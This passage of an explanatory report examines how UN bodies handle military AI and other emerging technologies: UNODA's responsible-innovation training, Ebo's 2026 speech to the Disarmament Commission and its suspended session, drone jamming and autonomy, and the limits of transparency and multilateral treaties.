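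The two tracks share their sponsors. South Korea co-sponsors the resolutions, hosted the second REAIM summit and paid for a series of talks that UNODA convened in 2025. UNODA's *Key Takeaways of The Military AI, Peace & Security Dialogues 2025* describes the talks as "a neutral setting" for states, researchers and industry. South Korea's funding does not show that the talks were slanted, but Russia already regards REAIM as a club of rivals and could easily object to UNODA relying on one of its founders for money.

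UNIDIR has found broader backing for the centre on AI, peace and security that it opened in June 2026. Geiss told reporters that all five major nuclear powers, including the United States, had contributed money to the centre. The United States apparently objects less to UN research on military AI than to UN decisions about it.

### Training the people who build it

Bruun and colleagues observe that the UN keeps the governance of military AI clearly separate from that of civilian AI. The technology itself crosses between the two areas, and one UNODA programme addresses this overlap. With SIPRI and funding from the European Union, the office has promoted responsible innovation, which means getting civilian AI developers to foresee and reduce the risk that others misuse their work in ways that threaten peace and security. The partners have held workshops, mainly for science and engineering students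 and people early in their careers, and published educational material, including a podcast.

The method is to think through how a project could be misused while it can still be changed. For example, a student who has trained a model to count vehicles in satellite images, so that a city can plan its roads, would ask who else might want it. With some retraining, the model could find military trucks or the cars of people fleeing a town. The student could then release a version that works only on coarse images, restrict who may download it, publish its error rates so that people don't trust it too much, or not release it.

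Such choices are easy to make at the design stage and much harder later, so training can plausibly prevent some careless releases. It may also lead engineers to object when an employer wants to sell to an army. But students rarely decide what a company sells. Once a model is public, anyone with modest skill can retrain it, and an army can ignore licence terms that forbid military use. Warnings about misuse of civilian work are also irrelevant to developers who already work for defence ministries, because they intend the military use.

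No known evaluation tracks what the trainees do in their jobs or identifies a product that one of them changed, so there is little basis for crediting the programme with any effect on how armies use AI.

UNIDIR began work in October 2026 on "practical, voluntary guidelines" for defence technology companies, software developers and their investors. These guidelines would address the companies that decide how a targeting screen presents its score and whether it shows how old the underlying intelligence is. A firm that slows its product down for safety could still lose the contract to one that does not. Defence ministries could remove that disadvantage by making the guidelines a condition of every purchase.

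## Why does Ebo say UN disarmament bodies are falling behind technology?

In his fullest public statement on new military technology, a speech to the Disarmament Commission in April 2026 on behalf of the High Representative, Ebo argued that technology is changing war faster than states can agree on rules, and that some technologies have no UN body to deal with them. The Commission had just been unable to hold its formal session because the United States would not accept new technology as an agenda item. In an earlier interview, Ebo said disarmament had stalled because of a lack of trust, which probably explains the Commission's failure better than the speed of technology does.

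### The April speech

In *Opening Statement to the United Nations Disarmament Commission*, Ebo (2026) warned that rules are not keeping up with new technologies such as AI, quantum systems and missiles, which he said "are reshaping conflict". The text is dated 9 April, but UNODA lists it under 13 April. The earlier date is probably right, because Ebo said a new UN body on cyber security had its first session the previous week, and that session opened on 30 March.

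Ebo gave the new body, the Global Mechanism, as one of two examples of states actively discussing a technology. The other was a working group on outer space, open to all UN members, which has until 2028 to consider how to prevent an arms race there. He said other technologies "still lack a dedicated home" in the UN's disarmament system.

Ebo did not list the technologies that lack a forum, but some of them appear in a report by Guterres that Ebo cited, the United Nations' *Current developments in science and technology and their potential impact* (2025), document A/80/237. Quantum computers may one day break the encryption that protects military networks, yet no intergovernmental process deals with quantum technology as a security problem. The General Assembly has passed no resolution on missiles in general since 2008, and the two international arrangements on missile technology are voluntary.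 AI is harder to classify because autonomous weapons had the Group of Governmental Experts, which Ebo did not mention, while other military AI had only the three days of exchanges planned for that June.

Ebo's last point, quoting A/80/237, was that synergies and convergences between technologies "have not received the same level of attention" as single technologies. The report carries the Secretary-General's authority, but UNODA prepared it, according to the United Nations' *Action 27(e)*, so Ebo was in effect citing his own office.

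### The jammed drone

Drones show why combinations matter. Suppose a pilot steers a small attack drone by radio while watching its camera feed. The enemy jams the signal and the army loses the drone. The army's engineers then add software that can navigate and follow a target without a signal. If the software also selects the target, the army has built an autonomous weapon while trying to overcome jamming.

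Guterres wrote in A/80/237 that jamming is leading to more AI in drones so that they rely less on vulnerable links. Some jammers now also use AI to sense the signals around them and adapt in real time, which gives drone makers another reason to do without a link.

The UN divides this subject among several bodies. The Group of Governmental Experts discusses autonomy, and governments report their trade in armed drones to the UN Register of Conventional Arms. All the UN discussions of jamming that Guterres lists took place in talks on outer space, where the main worry is satellites.

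The division could affect what a treaty says. If a treaty required that a human be able to call off any attack, the order to stop would have to travel over the same link that the enemy is jamming. An army under that rule might have to choose between obeying it and getting its drones through. Limits that the user sets before launch, such as a maximum area and flight time, would still work without a signal. Military advisers in Geneva surely know this, so the gap in expertise is smaller than it looks from the list of bodies. Guterres also proposed a modest remedy. He recommended that states identify forums in which to discuss such combinations, and did not ask for a new one.

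### How much a forum helps

Ebo's argument assumes that a technology is better off with its own UN process, but the evidence for this is mixed. Cyber security has been on the General Assembly's agenda since 1998, and outer space has been on the agenda of the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, since 1982. The cyber talks have produced norms of behaviour and a directory of officials other governments can contact, and the space talks have led to agreed recommendations, but neither has produced a new treaty. Even the Global Mechanism began with a Russian complaint about how its first chair was chosen, according to Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026). A decade of talks on autonomous weapons did not lead states to negotiate a protocol in November 2026.

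Small arms are a more encouraging case. Ebo briefed the Security Council on Nakamitsu's behalf in November 2025 and reported that more 3D-printed guns were reaching illicit markets, especially in Western Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean. Under the UN's tracing rules, every gun should carry a unique mark on an essential part so investigators can find out where it left legal possession. Marks are easier to erase from plastic than from steel, and people who print guns at home have little reason to add them.

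In 2024 states agreed that small arms must be marked effectively whatever they are made of. They also set up a technical expert group on new developments in small arms, which was due to meet for the first time in 2026. Ebo called this an important step. He also recommended chemical taggants, substances added to ammunition that help investigators trace it. He did not mention AI in the briefing. For small arms, states had an old process, a fairly narrow problem and a rule they could update, and they do not have all three for most uses of AI.

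### How the Commission lost its session

The Disarmament Commission met on 6 April 2026 to begin the last session of its three-year cycle. It had two subjects, nuclear disarmament and emerging technologies. According to Flatoff (2026), in *UN Disarmament Commission Suspends Meeting over U.S. Objections*, the US delegation refused to have emerging technologies on the agenda and wanted the working group on them removed. The delegation said the Commission was the wrong forum and accused the UN of seeking "centralized governance". Because the agenda needed consensus, the US objection also stopped formal work on nuclear weapons.

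A year earlier, the United States had apparently raised no objection to the same item. Germany and Russia, which agree on little else in this field, both expressed regret over the outcome in April.

Ebo expressed "profound disappointment" on behalf of the High Representative and warned that "we reinforce those claims that the United Nations is obsolete". He named no country. By saying "we", he spread the blame across all 193 members when one delegation, the United States, had refused, but a UN official who serves the Commission could hardly single out that country in front of it.

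Ebo called the failure a "tangible loss". The UN Disarmament Commission's *Chair's summary* (2025), which working group chair Julia Rodriguez wrote as a basis for recommendations in 2026, shows what the Commission lost on technology. Delegates had suggested that states notify each other of tests and deployments, voluntarily exchange technical information and report regularly on their laws and policies. Another proposal was to apply the two-tier approach for autonomous weapons to other technologies. Several delegations also raised the convergence of technologies, so the Commission could have discussed the gap Ebo described.

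But the delegates had no agreed definition of "emerging technologies". They disagreed on whether to address particular technologies or all of them, and on whether voluntary measures were enough. One view was that the Commission should discuss only how technology could help disarmament. Three more weeks would probably have produced a rather general text, which would not have been binding. The loss still mattered, because the Commission had agreed on recommendations about confidence-building in outer space as recently as 2023.

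The Disarmament Commission has also failed before, for reasons unrelated to new technology. Reaching Critical Will reports that by December 2005 the Commission had gone three years without an agenda, and that the United States had blocked consensus that year over the item on nuclear disarmament. The Commission held no substantive session between 2018 and 2022. A dispute over American visas for Russian delegates held up its work in 2020, according to the United Nations' *Disarmament Commission*. The Commission stops work when a major power objects strongly enough, and in 2026 the objection happened to be about technology.

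Delegates could still discuss the Commission's working methods informally, and Ebo welcomed that. France and Germany had circulated a paper on these methods on 31 March, and Russia its own on 8 April. Better methods would have helped in this case only if they had let the Commission start work without everyone's consent to the agenda, which would have meant giving up part of the veto.

### Trust

Ebo gave a more general explanation in his interview with Exclusive News. The page is undated and probably a reprint, but no earlier publication has turned up. He cited military spending for 2022 and Guterres's *New Agenda for Peace*, which appeared in July 2023, so the interview probably took place between then and April 2024, when the 2023 spending figures came out.

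Asked about what Guterres had called a "trust deficit disorder", a loss of faith in political institutions, Ebo answered that the deficit was growing and had stalled disarmament, because "as trust diminishes, nations tend to arm rather than disarm". This is plausible, but it leaves open what a government should do. If two neighbours arm because each fears the other, an appeal for trust gives neither a reason to stop first. Nakamitsu (2025), in *The Disarmament Agenda*, described the same problem as a feedback loop in which arming causes insecurity, which then justifies more arming.

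Ebo offered transparency as one remedy, saying that it builds confidence, prevents miscalculation and encourages restraint, and he pointed to the Register of Conventional Arms. The experience of the Cold War partly supports him. Nakamitsu recalled that notifications of missile launches, exercises and troop movements had helped avert catastrophe. The governments that sent them trusted each other very little, but neither side wanted its exercises mistaken for an attack, so this kind of transparency can come before trust.

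Ebo's remedy is less useful for software, and so is weakest for some of the technologies his April speech was about. Satellites can photograph missile silos and inspectors can count warheads. But two drones that look identical may run different programs, only one of which waits for an operator's approval, and an overnight update could remove that step. Even if an army announced a drone test, its rivals would have to take its word for how the drone chose its targets. Delegates in Rodriguez's working group noted that many new technologies are hard to supervise and have no international system of verification.

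The UN is still studying the problem. Guterres has asked his Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters to spend 2026 and 2027 on confidence-building measures and ways to rebuild trust. The first-stage report (United Nations, 2026) contains only initial findings.

States can also distrust the UN itself. Confidence in it is particularly low in the Middle East, North Africa, Latin America and Eastern Europe, according to UNIDIR's *Effective, inclusive participation can offer a path out of paralysis*. Notifying a rival of a missile test does not reduce this distrust. The American complaint about "centralized governance" concerned the UN's role rather than any rival's weapons, so more transparency between armies would probably not have saved the Commission's session.

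### One weapon or all of them, two states or all of them

Ebo also told Exclusive News that sorting disarmament by weapon type is "of limited value" because weapons and areas of conflict are interconnected. He gave the example of cyberattacks on nuclear systems. Nakamitsu has warned that hackers who feed false data into such a system could make a government misread what is happening, or even use a nuclear weapon inadvertently.

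Ebo's claim describes the risks convincingly, and the jammed drone supports it. It is less helpful to treaty writers, who must define what a treaty covers in terms that let inspectors recognise it. In the same answer, Ebo praised the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines, which covers a single type of weapon. Rodriguez's group had a very broad subject, and after two years it could not say what that subject included.

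He was equally firm that multilateral agreements work better than bilateral ones, because they create obligations for more countries. But in April, on behalf of the High Representative, he expressed regret at the end of New START, a bilateral treaty that limited the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia. Its caps and mandatory inspections ended when it expired on 5 February 2026. No multilateral treaty gives nuclear rivals comparable checks on each other's arsenals.

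A call for wider talks can delay narrower ones. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to New START's central limits while the two sides discussed a successor. The Arms Control Association reports that Donald Trump did not respond, and that when the treaty expired his team called for "multilateral" talks that would include China. China's growing arsenal is a good reason to include it, but in the meantime nobody is bound by any limits.

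Wide membership weakens a text most when every member can block it. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the "watered-down agreement" on autonomous weapons that November to opposition from countries such as the United States and Russia. Supporters of the mine ban avoided this by negotiating outside the CCW, and got a strict treaty that most countries joined, though the United States, Russia and China did not. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left because they fear Russia, which is what Ebo said happens when trust falls.

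Ebo's preference for multilateral agreements makes more sense for small drones than for nuclear missiles. The United States and Russia own most of the world's nuclear weapons, so a treaty between them can cover most of these weapons. But armed groups already build attack drones from commercial models, and a treaty between the two countries would not bind those groups.
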